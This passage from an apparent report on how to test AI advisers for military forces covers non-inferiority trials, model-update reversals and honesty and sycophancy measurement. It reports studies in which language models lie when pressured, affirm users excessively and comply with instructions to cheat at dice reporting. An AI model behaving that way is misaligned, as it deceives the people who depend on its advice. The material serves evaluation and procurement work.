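If switching costs 5 million and L is 10 million, the gain has to exceed 0.02 over 50 decisions, but only 0.001 over 1,000.

The weakness of this standard is that a poor incumbent makes it easy to meet. If the present method is as poor as the quick judgement of Friedman's officials, even an adviser that always answers 50 per cent counts as an improvement. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare a new treatment with a standard one. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, argues that such comparisons are reliable when the standard treatment has a large and precisely measured effect. Comparing two treatments that both lack good evidence typically does little to advance knowledge, according to *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*.

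Requiring an adviser to beat the system in use can rule out a useful adviser when the current system is strong. An adviser that scored 0.10 on the Canadian intelligence unit's questions would do worse than the unit, which scored 0.074 (lower is better). The same adviser could still be a clear improvement for a night watch that has no time for the unit's reviews, so a buyer can reject it for the unit and accept it for the night watch.

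### Running both systems side by side

In a side-by-side trial, the incumbent and the new system receive the same live questions and files at the same time. Officers see only the incumbent's answers. Testers store the new system's answers and, once the outcomes are known, subtract one system's squared error from the other's on each question, as in the comparison with people.

Successive models tend to make similar errors, so a trial comparing them needs fewer questions. If their squared errors have a correlation of 0.9, instead of the 0.7 assumed for people and machines, a margin of 0.01 requires about 500 questions instead of 1,390.

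Contamination can also make the two systems' answers similar. If the new system draws on staff reports that analysts wrote with the incumbent's help, the two will look more alike than they are. Drug trials have this problem when patients switch treatments. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent.

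Warnings can change outcomes too. Suppose the incumbent forecasts an attack, the officer reinforces, and the enemy calls the attack off. The trial then records a false alarm for the incumbent and a success for a new system that forecast no attack. Testers should log what officers did and report separately the weeks when officers acted on a warning.

A trial of easy questions will show little difference between any two systems. *Through the looking glass* explains that this matters more for a "no worse" test than for a test of improvement, because a finding of no difference lets the new treatment pass even when the trial could not have distinguished good treatments from bad ones. European drug regulators therefore suggest adding a placebo group where possible, though withholding a proven treatment is often unethical. Defence testers do not face this ethical problem, because their placebo is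 a forecast that always states the base rate. If the incumbent cannot beat that forecast on the trial questions, matching the incumbent is little evidence that the new system is useful.

The average difference should be reported with the number of reversals, which are questions that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. Counting a probability forecast as right or wrong requires a cut-off, such as the 30 per cent above which an officer would move units. If the old system is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and the new one on 850, there could be anywhere from 0 to 150 reversals.

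| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 700 | 100 |
| Old system wrong | 150 | 50 |

The net gain of 50 correct answers does not show the 100 reversals. The same two accuracy figures could result from any number of reversals between 0 and 150. Some reversals are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Running the incumbent twice shows roughly how many to expect from noise alone.

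### Why reversals harm experienced users

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate, up from 95, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now act on bad advice about these patients because she has learned to trust the system on them.

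They tested this in an online game. Paid participants had to decide whether objects were defective, with help from an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and having the answer worked out independently earned nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Participants could make money only by learning which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares.

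Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85 per cent. Participants did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced new ones, they did worse than people would have done with the old system. Their results steadied as they relearned its faults. Someone who accepted every answer would have gained an average of 1 cent a round from either update, so the update that added errors harmed people who had learned when to trust the system.

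Participants in the game learned after every round whether they had been right, while a staff officer may wait weeks for an outcome and so take much longer to relearn. But participants could not judge the objects for themselves, whereas an experienced officer might notice that a forecast looks odd.

Ordinary retraining can produce a model that gets many cases wrong that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. In one test on predicting hospital deaths, the second model was better at ranking patients by risk but was right on only 40 per cent of the cases the first had got right. Better ranking does not guarantee more correct predictions. If the first model was right about more than 62.5 per cent of patients, the second was less accurate overall, even if it corrected every one of the first model's errors.

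A developer can reduce reversals by changing what the training minimises:

training loss = L꜀ + λD

Here L꜀ is the usual loss over all examples, D is the loss on only the examples the old model got right, and λ sets how much weight those examples get. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could remove some reversals with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to individual users, but the gains varied widely from user to user.

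The buyer of a commercial model usually has no say in how the vendor trains it, but can still use the contract to limit reversals and can warn users where they cluster. The Department of Defense manual, which does not cover generative AI, requires test plans to identify changes in performance and relate them to earlier tests. It also requires testers to support a return to a prior version if problems appear.

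### Five purchases in a row

Suppose the first adviser has a Brier score of 0.10, and each replacement is allowed to score up to 0.01 worse than the system before it. Five successive replacements score 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. Each passes its test, but the last one's score is 50 per cent worse than the first adviser's. If L is 10 million, an average decision with the last replacement costs 250,000 more than it did with the first adviser.

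Each step may look reasonable. One replacement has a cheaper licence, another runs on a computer small enough for a vehicle, and another arrives because the vendor has retired its predecessor. The buyer should at least check that the compensating benefit exists. Cardiologists accepted some loss of efficacy from dissolving heart scaffolds because these were supposed to need a shorter course of medication and cause fewer late clots. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* points out that such benefits may be absent, or that the device may even do worse than usual care.

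The likelihood of drift depends on how the buyer tests. If testers only check whether the measured score is within the margin, a system that is truly 0.01 worse passes about half the time, and five such systems in a row pass about 3 per cent of the time. A non-inferiority test, which allows for chance, passes such a system only one time in 20, so five successive passes are extremely unlikely. Smaller declines are more likely to pass. With 5,560 questions per test, a system that is truly 0.005 worse has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and five in a row pass about a third of the time, which brings the score to 0.125. A longer test does not prevent this, because each decline is within the margin.

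### What happened with drugs

Medical statisticians call this drift biocreep. When a proven drug exists, researchers often cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they test whether the new drug is non-inferior to the proven one. The new drug may then become the comparator for the next trial. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) trace the concern to at least 2003.

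Bio-creep, the gradual loss of effectiveness when new drugs are accepted for being not much worse than approved ones, is less common than the arithmetic of repeated losses might suggest. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an approved drug. Each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. When each drug worked equally well in every trial, at most 6 per cent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in many settings none did.

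The rate rose to as much as 16.3 per cent when the share of patients who could benefit shrank from trial to trial. Collecting five times as many patient outcomes per trial reduced it only to about 10 per cent. Chains that went wrong tended to begin with a drug whose first trial had overstated its effect. In the worst case, where the analysis also treated the old drug's estimated effect as exact, 48 per cent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

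A military adviser's skill could fade in a similar way if the adversary changes tactics or a sensor stops working. A new system that matches the incumbent may then be much weaker than the incumbent was when the buyer accepted it. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials. A defence buyer can do better by including the base-rate forecast in every new trial, to measure how much of its advantage over that forecast the incumbent has kept.

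Gladstone and Vach also examined 174 real trials. They assumed that 69 per cent of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the standard, and calculated how well each trial's margin would filter them out. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56 per cent chance of being worse, though "worse" includes tiny differences that a non-inferiority trial is designed to permit. The result also depends on the assumed mix. With equal numbers of better and worse treatments, the average chance was 36 per cent.

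### Devices that resemble earlier devices

American medical devices offer a longer record of chained comparisons. Most moderate-risk devices that need review reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That earlier device, the predicate, may have reached the market the same way. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that clearance shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The chains often lead back to products sold before 1976, which the FDA never individually assessed for safety and effectiveness.

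*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. Of the 74 with usable records, 52 descended from products that predated 1976, and the other 22 could not be traced further because paperwork was missing. Twelve of the 74 descended from meshes that manufacturers had since recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The clearance process gave little assurance that the new meshes were free of those flaws, though descent alone does not prove that they shared them.

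A device's purpose can also drift. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test for identifying where a tumour began, which the FDA cleared in 2008 as equivalent to software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders. That software had itself been cleared as equivalent to a test for illicit drugs. All three compared samples with a database. An armed force could make the same mistake by accepting an adviser for attack warnings because it performs like one that forecasts spare-parts demand.

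The outcomes have been less bad than this history might suggest. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, though it considered the data collected after sale too poor to show much about safety. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* studied devices cleared in 2020 and found that most product categories had few complaints and very few recalls of the most serious kind. Long use provides some evidence that a device works, and the same is true of a planning tool that staff have relied on for ten years, if somebody has recorded its errors.

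### Keeping the first system as a comparator

If each new system is compared only with the one it replaces, small losses can add up over successive replacements. The simple fix is to compare it with the first accepted system as well. Suppose lower scores are better, the first adviser scored 0.10, and a new system may score at most 0.01 worse. A replacement that scores 0.11 passes. The next one, at 0.12, is within 0.01 of the system it would replace, but it fails because it is 0.02 worse than the first.

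The FDA uses a version of this rule for minor changes to devices. A maker may change a device several times without a new submission, but under FDA guidance from 1997 it must compare each new version with the one the agency last cleared, not with its own latest modification. The law firm AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices* reports that the agency kept this principle in 2017 and added that makers should assess multiple changes both separately and together.

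*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several approval rules for software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. In one scenario, the developer kept proposing slightly worse models. In another, the models improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the final model's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identified. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detected, followed almost the same pattern.

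| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Early improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved model | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing only with the last model allowed the decline, while comparing only with the first let the developer throw away later improvements. Using both comparisons handles those two scenarios, but a gradual decline could still erase improvements. Suppose the first adviser scores 0.15, where lower is better, and later ones improve to 0.10. A series of replacements, each 0.01 worse than the last, could then return to 0.15 with every one passing both tests. Comparing each new system with every accepted system, or at least with the best so far, prevents this.

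The stricter rule, which compares each update with every approved model, slows down good updates. In a simulation with large, frequent improvements, it gave an average specificity of 0.753 over the whole period, against 0.770 for comparing with only the last approved model. It also performed poorly when the models' relative performance kept changing, with an average specificity of 0.687, lower than the 0.711 from never updating. An adversary who changes tactics often could create similar conditions, and no choice of past model as the comparator would solve that problem.

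This comparison assumes that the first system was worth matching and that testers can still run it. The oldest surgical meshes were not worth matching, since being first did not make them safe. Testers may also lose access to a model on a vendor's servers when the vendor retires it. The contract therefore needs to secure continued access to the exact version the buyer accepted, including its settings. Testers also need to give that version the same current files as the new system, or it will lose because its information is out of date.

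## Whether honesty can have a human baseline

Testers can score a forecast against its outcome, but judging honesty also requires evidence of what the adviser believed. Researchers can estimate this for language models, but apparently nobody has done so for intelligence analysts. A buyer who wants an adviser "as honest as our staff" therefore has no published figure to put in the contract.

### Estimating what a model believes

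The usual way to test a model's honesty is to ask it the same question with and without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,500 such tests. Each concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a task in which a false answer would help, such as drafting a press statement. Testers also ask about the same fact three times in separate neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no items. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model reads the replies and records which version of the statement each one asserts. An answer under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if it is true.

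Among the ten models in the published ranking, the lie rate ran from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the method now matters more than the rates. But the finding that more capable models were not more honest is still relevant to buyers. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

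The scoring is too rough for a strict limit. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86.4 per cent. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 83.6 per cent of the time. Scoring this accurate can separate a rate of 27 per cent from one of 63 per cent. But suppose an adviser lies on 1 per cent of items, and the judge catches 90 per cent of lies but also flags 5 per cent of honest answers. The measured rate is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5.9 per cent, and roughly five in six of the flagged answers are honest. People would have to check the flagged answers before a buyer could enforce a low limit.

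The way testers count evasive answers can also reverse a ranking. Ren and colleagues divide lies by all items, including those where the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Suppose one adviser lies on 20 per cent of items, answers honestly on 30 per cent and evades 50 per cent, while a second lies on 25 per cent, answers honestly on 70 per cent and evades 5 per cent. The first has the lower lie rate across all items, but if testers count only answers that take a position, the rates are 40 per cent for the first and 26 per cent for the second. An officer who needs an answer would prefer the second adviser, so the contract should exclude evasive answers from the lie rate and limit them separately.

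*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) shows that a model can also get a low lie rate by failing to answer the question. The study trained two open models, QwQ and R1, to stop deceiving, and its main method halved the rate at which they lied about facts when playing a persona under pressure. One variant also gave QwQ low rates, but in 32 per cent of its attempts under pressure the model's reasoning never finished, and about 10 per cent of its replies answered a question it had invented.

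### Which false statements count

A model can write something false without lying to its user. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario in MASK, one of which asks the model to write disinformation. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors* treats complying with such a request as a matter of harmlessness, separate from honesty toward the user. This distinction matters to armed forces because they routinely plan deception. If an officer orders an adviser to draft a fake radio message for the enemy to intercept, and it does so, it has told that officer nothing false. Testers should therefore score disinformation requests separately.

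Role-play is harder to classify, such as when an officer asks the adviser to speak as the enemy commander in a wargame. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a role-playing prompt may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) measures lying against the model's "default belief", the answer it gives consistently in five tries as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model lies if it contradicts its default belief while in character. Testers following different papers could therefore score the same transcript differently. It would be reasonable to excuse an adviser's false statements only when the officer chose the role and knows the adviser is playing it.

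MASK counts outright falsehoods but ignores omissions, so an adviser could leave out the one report that undermines the commander's plan and still pass. One of the six scenarios could be adapted to catch such omissions, because it puts the relevant facts in the prompt and testers need no separate questions about belief. A defence tester could include a report that a bridge is down, say that the commander wants to cross it, and check whether the briefing mentions the damage.

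All tests that rely on neutral questions assume that a model answers honestly when nothing pushes it to lie. The adviser described earlier that reports 30 per cent every week, whatever it estimates, would pass because it would give the same answer with and without pressure. Some researchers try to find hidden beliefs with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* evaluates eight existing probes and reports failures when models play a role. A buyer who can access a model only through the vendor's servers usually cannot use probes.

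Other tests look for contradictions in what a model says and does. In *Lying to Win* (2026), a model secretly picks an object from a list. The testers then copy the conversation and ask about a different object in each copy. If the model answers "no" for every object on the list, at least one answer must be false. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) compares the actions that nine models announced in games with the actions they then took. It also examines the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements to separate a change of mind from conscious deception. A buyer could check an adviser's claims about its own work in a similar way, without having to estimate what the adviser believes. For example, the adviser might say that it read all 40 reports when the log shows that it opened 12.

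### Flattery compared with human advice

A military AI adviser will often face pressure from the person it serves. AI researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. To test for it, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks a model a science question, then asks again on behalf of a user who claims expertise and states an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the study counts that as a sycophantic lie. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which statements as simple as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7 per cent of the time.

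Such a switch isn't always dishonest. A mathematician's opinion is some evidence about a mathematical question, and a person who was unsure might reasonably defer to it. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offer new evidence. In a military test, the pressure should come from what the commander wants, because what the commander knows might be a good reason to change the answer.

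The best-known comparison with people concerns personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

| Questions | People who affirmed the user | Models |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice (3,027) | 39% | 48% more than people |
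| Disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong (2,000) | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions (6,560) | No figure | 47% |

The 48 per cent is probably a difference in percentage points, since the study also reports the 51 per cent as a difference from a baseline of zero. That would mean models affirmed users about 87 per cent of the time on the general requests. If the 48 per cent is a relative increase, they did so about 58 per cent of the time. A contract that allows an adviser to flatter "10 per cent more than people" has to specify whether that is in percentage points or a relative increase.

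A military buyer also couldn't copy the human figures. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the human replies to general requests came from professional columnists and the top-voted answers on Reddit, an online forum. The human figure for the disputes is zero because the researchers took only posts where the community had ruled against the user. A major who criticizes a general's conduct may lose a promotion, a risk that strangers on Reddit don't face. An adviser that matched the Reddit baseline might well be franker than most military staffs.

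Officers' opinions of an adviser are no substitute for a test. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic replies more and rated them higher in quality, although the replies made them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. A headquarters that tries two advisers and buys the one its officers prefer may therefore be buying the more sycophantic one.

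A tester can also detect flattery without a human baseline by describing the same dispute from each side. *When the market asks no price* reports that models tested on the ELEPHANT benchmark affirmed both sides of a moral conflict 48 per cent of the time. An adviser fails this test if it tells the army that the army's plan is better and then tells the air force that the air force's plan is better, regardless of what people would have done.

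### People and machines told to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models more directly. Participants reported private die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported for themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents who would report on their behalf. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved similarly.

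This avoids the problem of estimating beliefs, because the agent knows what the die showed. It also shows how much a human baseline for honesty depends on the situation. Almost everyone is honest when acting for themselves, but about half cheat when somebody instructs them to. Only a few cents were at stake and no agent was risking a career, so the refusal rate among staff officers could be quite different. A buyer could run a version with the actual adviser and staff, asking both to report a false casualty count to higher command.

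### What analysts report about pressure

For years, American intelligence analysts have answered surveys about pressure. In 2022 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked staff involved in analysis whether they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year. Eighteen per cent said yes. Of those, 26 per cent said it had happened once or twice, 38 per cent several times but less than monthly, 30 per cent weekly or monthly, and 6 per cent daily.

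Reported distortion can be much higher in one headquarters than elsewhere. Ali (2016), in *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts fear superiors distorting findings*, reported that 40 per cent of respondents at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said in the 2015 survey that somebody had tried to distort or suppress their analysis. The average elsewhere was 13 per cent. In later ODNI surveys, four of 55 Central Command respondents reported distortion in 2021 and nine of 39 did in 2022. The wording changed between 2015 and 2021, so the counts cannot show whether conditions improved after the earlier scandal. Participation was voluntary, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

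These figures all count people who met pressure, so they are not lie rates, which count statements. Suppose 100 analysts each write 200 judgements a year, and 18 of them have judgements distorted. If each of the 18 has two judgements distorted a year, 0.18 per cent of all judgements are distorted. If each has one distorted a week, the share is 4.7 per cent. A distorted report is also not always dishonest, because a manager who rewrites a judgement may sincerely think the analyst wrong.

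The surveys could also miss the behaviour closest to lying. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf concludes from experience as an intelligence ombudsman that politicisation is rare, using a definition that includes analysts who change their own analysis to support or oppose a policy. But an analyst who quietly softens a judgement to please a superior may not feel that anybody has distorted it, and could answer "no" to the survey.

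Pressure seems to have increased recently, although the evidence is indirect. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes a 2026 report in *The Atlantic* that significantly more CIA employees have used the agency's own survey to voice concern about political influence since President Trump returned to office. The agency has not published the results. An insider's account in Lawfare from July 2026 describes public firings and clearances revoked for dissent. If such pressure makes employees less honest, a human baseline from 2026 would be more lenient than one from a year with less pressure.

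### Whether AI should meet a stricter rule

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for holding AI systems to stricter standards of truthfulness than people. It also defines "negligent falsehoods" as false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. These are easier to judge than lies because the test does not depend on what the adviser believed. For example, an adviser is negligent if it reports that a bridge is open when it has a file showing that the bridge is down.

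Scale, the most obvious argument for strictness, does not by itself justify requiring an AI adviser to lie less often than the analysts it replaces. An adviser that makes 200 statements a year to each of 1,000 officers will tell 2,000 lies a year if 1 per cent of its statements are lies. If it replaces 1,000 analysts who each made 200 statements a year and lied at the same rate, the total stays the same. Scale does justify a lower rate where the adviser adds statements that nobody made before, or where one weakness makes every copy tell the same lie at once, leaving no colleague to contradict it.

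A machine that lies as often as a person may also do more harm if its lies are harder to spot. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared transcripts of the party game Mafia, in which some players must conceal their role, and found that language models were consistently harder to detect than people. This is a human baseline for skill at lying, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate how often an adviser would lie to its own side.

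Accountability gives the argument more support. An analyst who falsifies a report risks dismissal, and that risk applies even to reports that nobody checks. Nobody can discipline a model, and a vendor pays a contractual penalty only after somebody discovers the lie. But superiors can also use the threat of dismissal to make analysts less honest, as the *Lawfare* account suggests.

A strict honesty standard should also be easier to impose on a machine, because honesty can damage an analyst's career, while a developer can change a model's behaviour for all its users at once. Ren and colleagues improved the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent just by adding an instruction to be honest. The remaining lies are harder to remove. Köbis and colleagues found that explicit, task-specific prohibitions worked best against cheating, but a headquarters would have to write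 one for each kind of dishonesty it could foresee.

The objection to demanding almost no lies from an AI adviser is that it is a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. The same could be true of honesty, since a buyer may never have measured how often its own staff lie. Rejecting an adviser that shades its judgements less than the analysts do would leave officers with worse advice.

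In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the transparency argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and if so, wanting it to be more transparent is a mistake. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

The claim that there is no reason to ask for more once an adviser matches human performance is hard to accept for honesty. If analysts and the adviser both shade their judgements, the officer has reason to want less shading from both, and a buyer can make demands of a vendor before signing that no commander can make of an existing staff. The double-standard charge is more convincing as a warning about rejecting an adviser. A buyer may reasonably ask an adviser to be more honest than people, but should know what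 officers will rely on if it fails to meet that standard.

### The three standards applied to honesty

A fixed ceiling limits the share of answers that contradict the adviser's belief. Testers can already measure this share for checkable facts and for files they write themselves, if people review the flagged answers. For probabilities, testers can compare the adviser's estimate when asked neutrally with its estimate under pressure, and count only shifts larger than its normal variation between attempts.

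A buyer can use the earlier cost calculation to set a limit on how often an adviser may lie. If an attack on unprepared units costs 10 million, a lie that moves a calibrated estimate by 50 points costs 1.25 million on average (half of 0.5², times 10 million). A buyer who will tolerate a cost of 25,000 per decision can therefore allow such lies in 2 per cent of decisions. The rate in tests will be higher than the rate in service, because the tests are designed to provoke lies. If only one decision in ten involves comparable pressure, an adviser that lies in 20 per cent of tests would lie in about 2 per cent of decisions in service. Few buyers would accept such an adviser, which suggests that the calculation leaves out something they value, such as being able to trust the adviser when the pressure is greatest.

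Published data are not enough to measure parity with analysts, but a headquarters could collect its own. Testers would give all the analysts the same file, tell a random half that the commander hopes to send troops on leave, and ask everyone for the probability of an attack. Suppose that half averages 40 per cent and the others average 55. The 15-point gap is an estimate of how far the commander's wishes shifted the answers, and it doesn't require knowing what any individual analyst believed. The adviser can answer both versions in separate sessions, which gives a gap to compare with the analysts'. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 50 give a standard error of 4 points, so the test would detect a gap of 15 but could easily miss one of 5. Analysts who know that the commander is imaginary may also be more willing than usual to contradict him.

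Improvement over the previous model is the easiest standard to apply, because testers can run both models on the same items. On MASK, the lie rate fell from 33.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.6 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 1,500 items, the standard error of that difference is at most about 1.7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller drop from 44.5 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 43.5 per cent with GPT-4.5 Preview could easily be due to chance.

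A fair comparison uses only items on which both models hold a consistent belief. Otherwise a newer model that knows more has more opportunities to lie. The standard also lets a buyer accept a model that lies on a quarter of the items, as long as its predecessor lied more often.

### Why no observed lies does not mean a zero rate

A vendor may report that its adviser told no lies in testing. If the true lie rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

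p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, the limit is about 1 per cent. An adviser that lied once in every 100 comparable situations would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through such a test without lying.

| Independent trials | Highest lie rate allowed by no lies | Highest allowed by one lie | Chance that an adviser with a 0.1% lie rate tells none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 90% |
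| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 5% |

The last column shows why a contract should not require zero lies. An adviser that lies on average once in 1,000 trials would fail a 300-trial test about a quarter of the time and a 3,000-trial test almost always, so the rule gives vendors a reason to prefer short tests. A better contract would state the highest tolerable rate of lying and let the number of trials determine how many lies the adviser may tell.

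Trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 answers, but if the adviser always responds to a scenario in the same way, those answers provide only as much information as 30 trials. Finding no lies would then be consistent with a lying rate of up to 9.5 per cent.

Even a long test measures honesty only under the kinds of pressure it includes. GPT-4o had a deception rate of 0.00 per cent in all three conditions of *Lying to Win*, including one with a threat of shutdown, but it lied on 44.5 per cent of the items in MASK.

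## False alarms, missed warnings and misplaced confidence

An adviser that reports its estimates honestly will still make errors, and in warning work missed attacks usually do far more harm than false alarms. A missed attack can kill people, while a false alarm mostly means wasted fuel, cancelled leave and some loss of the staff's trust.

### Fifty errors each

Suppose two advisers answer the same 1,000 warning questions, and attacks follow in 50 cases. Adviser A misses 10 attacks and raises 40 false alarms, while adviser B misses 30 and raises 20. Each makes 50 errors, so both are 95 per cent accurate. They also have the same precision, because half of each adviser's warnings are right. But A warns of 80 per cent of the attacks, while B warns of only 40 per cent.

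If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does *r* units, A does 10r + 40 units of harm and B does 30r + 20. When a miss is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the totals are 240 for A and 620 for B. They are equal when *r* is 1, and B does less harm only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. That is possible where a warning triggers something dangerous, such as a mobilisation that the other side might respond to.

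The two advisers tie when *r* is 1 because they make the same number of errors. A further adviser, D, misses only 2 attacks but raises 200 false alarms, so it is 79.8 per cent accurate. With each missed attack weighted by *r*, its error total is 2*r* + 200, which equals A's when *r* is 20. Above that ratio, D is the better choice, although it is less accurate than A.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | A | B | D | Never warning | Always warning |
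|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 35 | 201 | 25 | 950 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 202 | 50 | 950 |
| 20 | 240 | 620 | 240 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 50 | 540 | 1,520 | 300 | 2,500 | 950 |

The last two columns matter because a system that never warns also makes exactly 50 errors. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), on predicting financial crises, points out that always predicting the more common outcome can easily be better than relying on an imperfect model. B is not the sole best choice at any ratio in the table.

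The ratio *r* follows from the earlier C/L rule. A false alarm wastes C, the cost of moving, and a miss loses L − C more than moving would have, so *r* is (L − C)/C. A ratio of 20 means officers should move whenever the chance of attack exceeds about 5 per cent.

### What the three standards do with these errors

Under a fixed threshold of 95 per cent accuracy, A, B and the system that never warns pass, and D fails however harmful a miss is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to assuming that false alarms and misses are equally harmful. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. Proper scores such as the Brier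 score appeared in fewer than 15 per cent.

An incumbent comparison can go wrong in the same way. If the system in use never warns, neither A nor B reduces the number of errors, but if a missed warning counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, A would cut the weighted total from 1,000 units to 240.

Suppose the buyer uses a human baseline, and the analysts miss 25 attacks and raise 15 false alarms on the same questions. A fails a comparison of total errors because the analysts make only 40, even though their errors cost 515 units and A's cost 240. A also fails if the buyer requires it to match the analysts on each kind of error, because it raises more false alarms. Either way, the buyer has adopted the analysts' reluctance to raise false alarms without deciding whether that reluctance is a good idea.

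The analysts may not have decided how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm either. Anyone who warns only when the probability of an attack exceeds *t* is acting as if a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. For example, an analyst who warns when an attack is more likely than not treats the two errors as equally bad. *t* can also depend on the most recent failure. Mandel and Barnes mention "accountability ping-pong", in which agencies change their tolerance for misses and false alarms in response to pressure. A baseline measured just after a surprise attack could reflect much more tolerance for false alarms than one measured a year earlier.

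Fear of blame can have the same effect. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) recounts how an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. An analyst who remembers such a case has a good personal reason to warn too often, which adds to officials' general tendency towards false positives.

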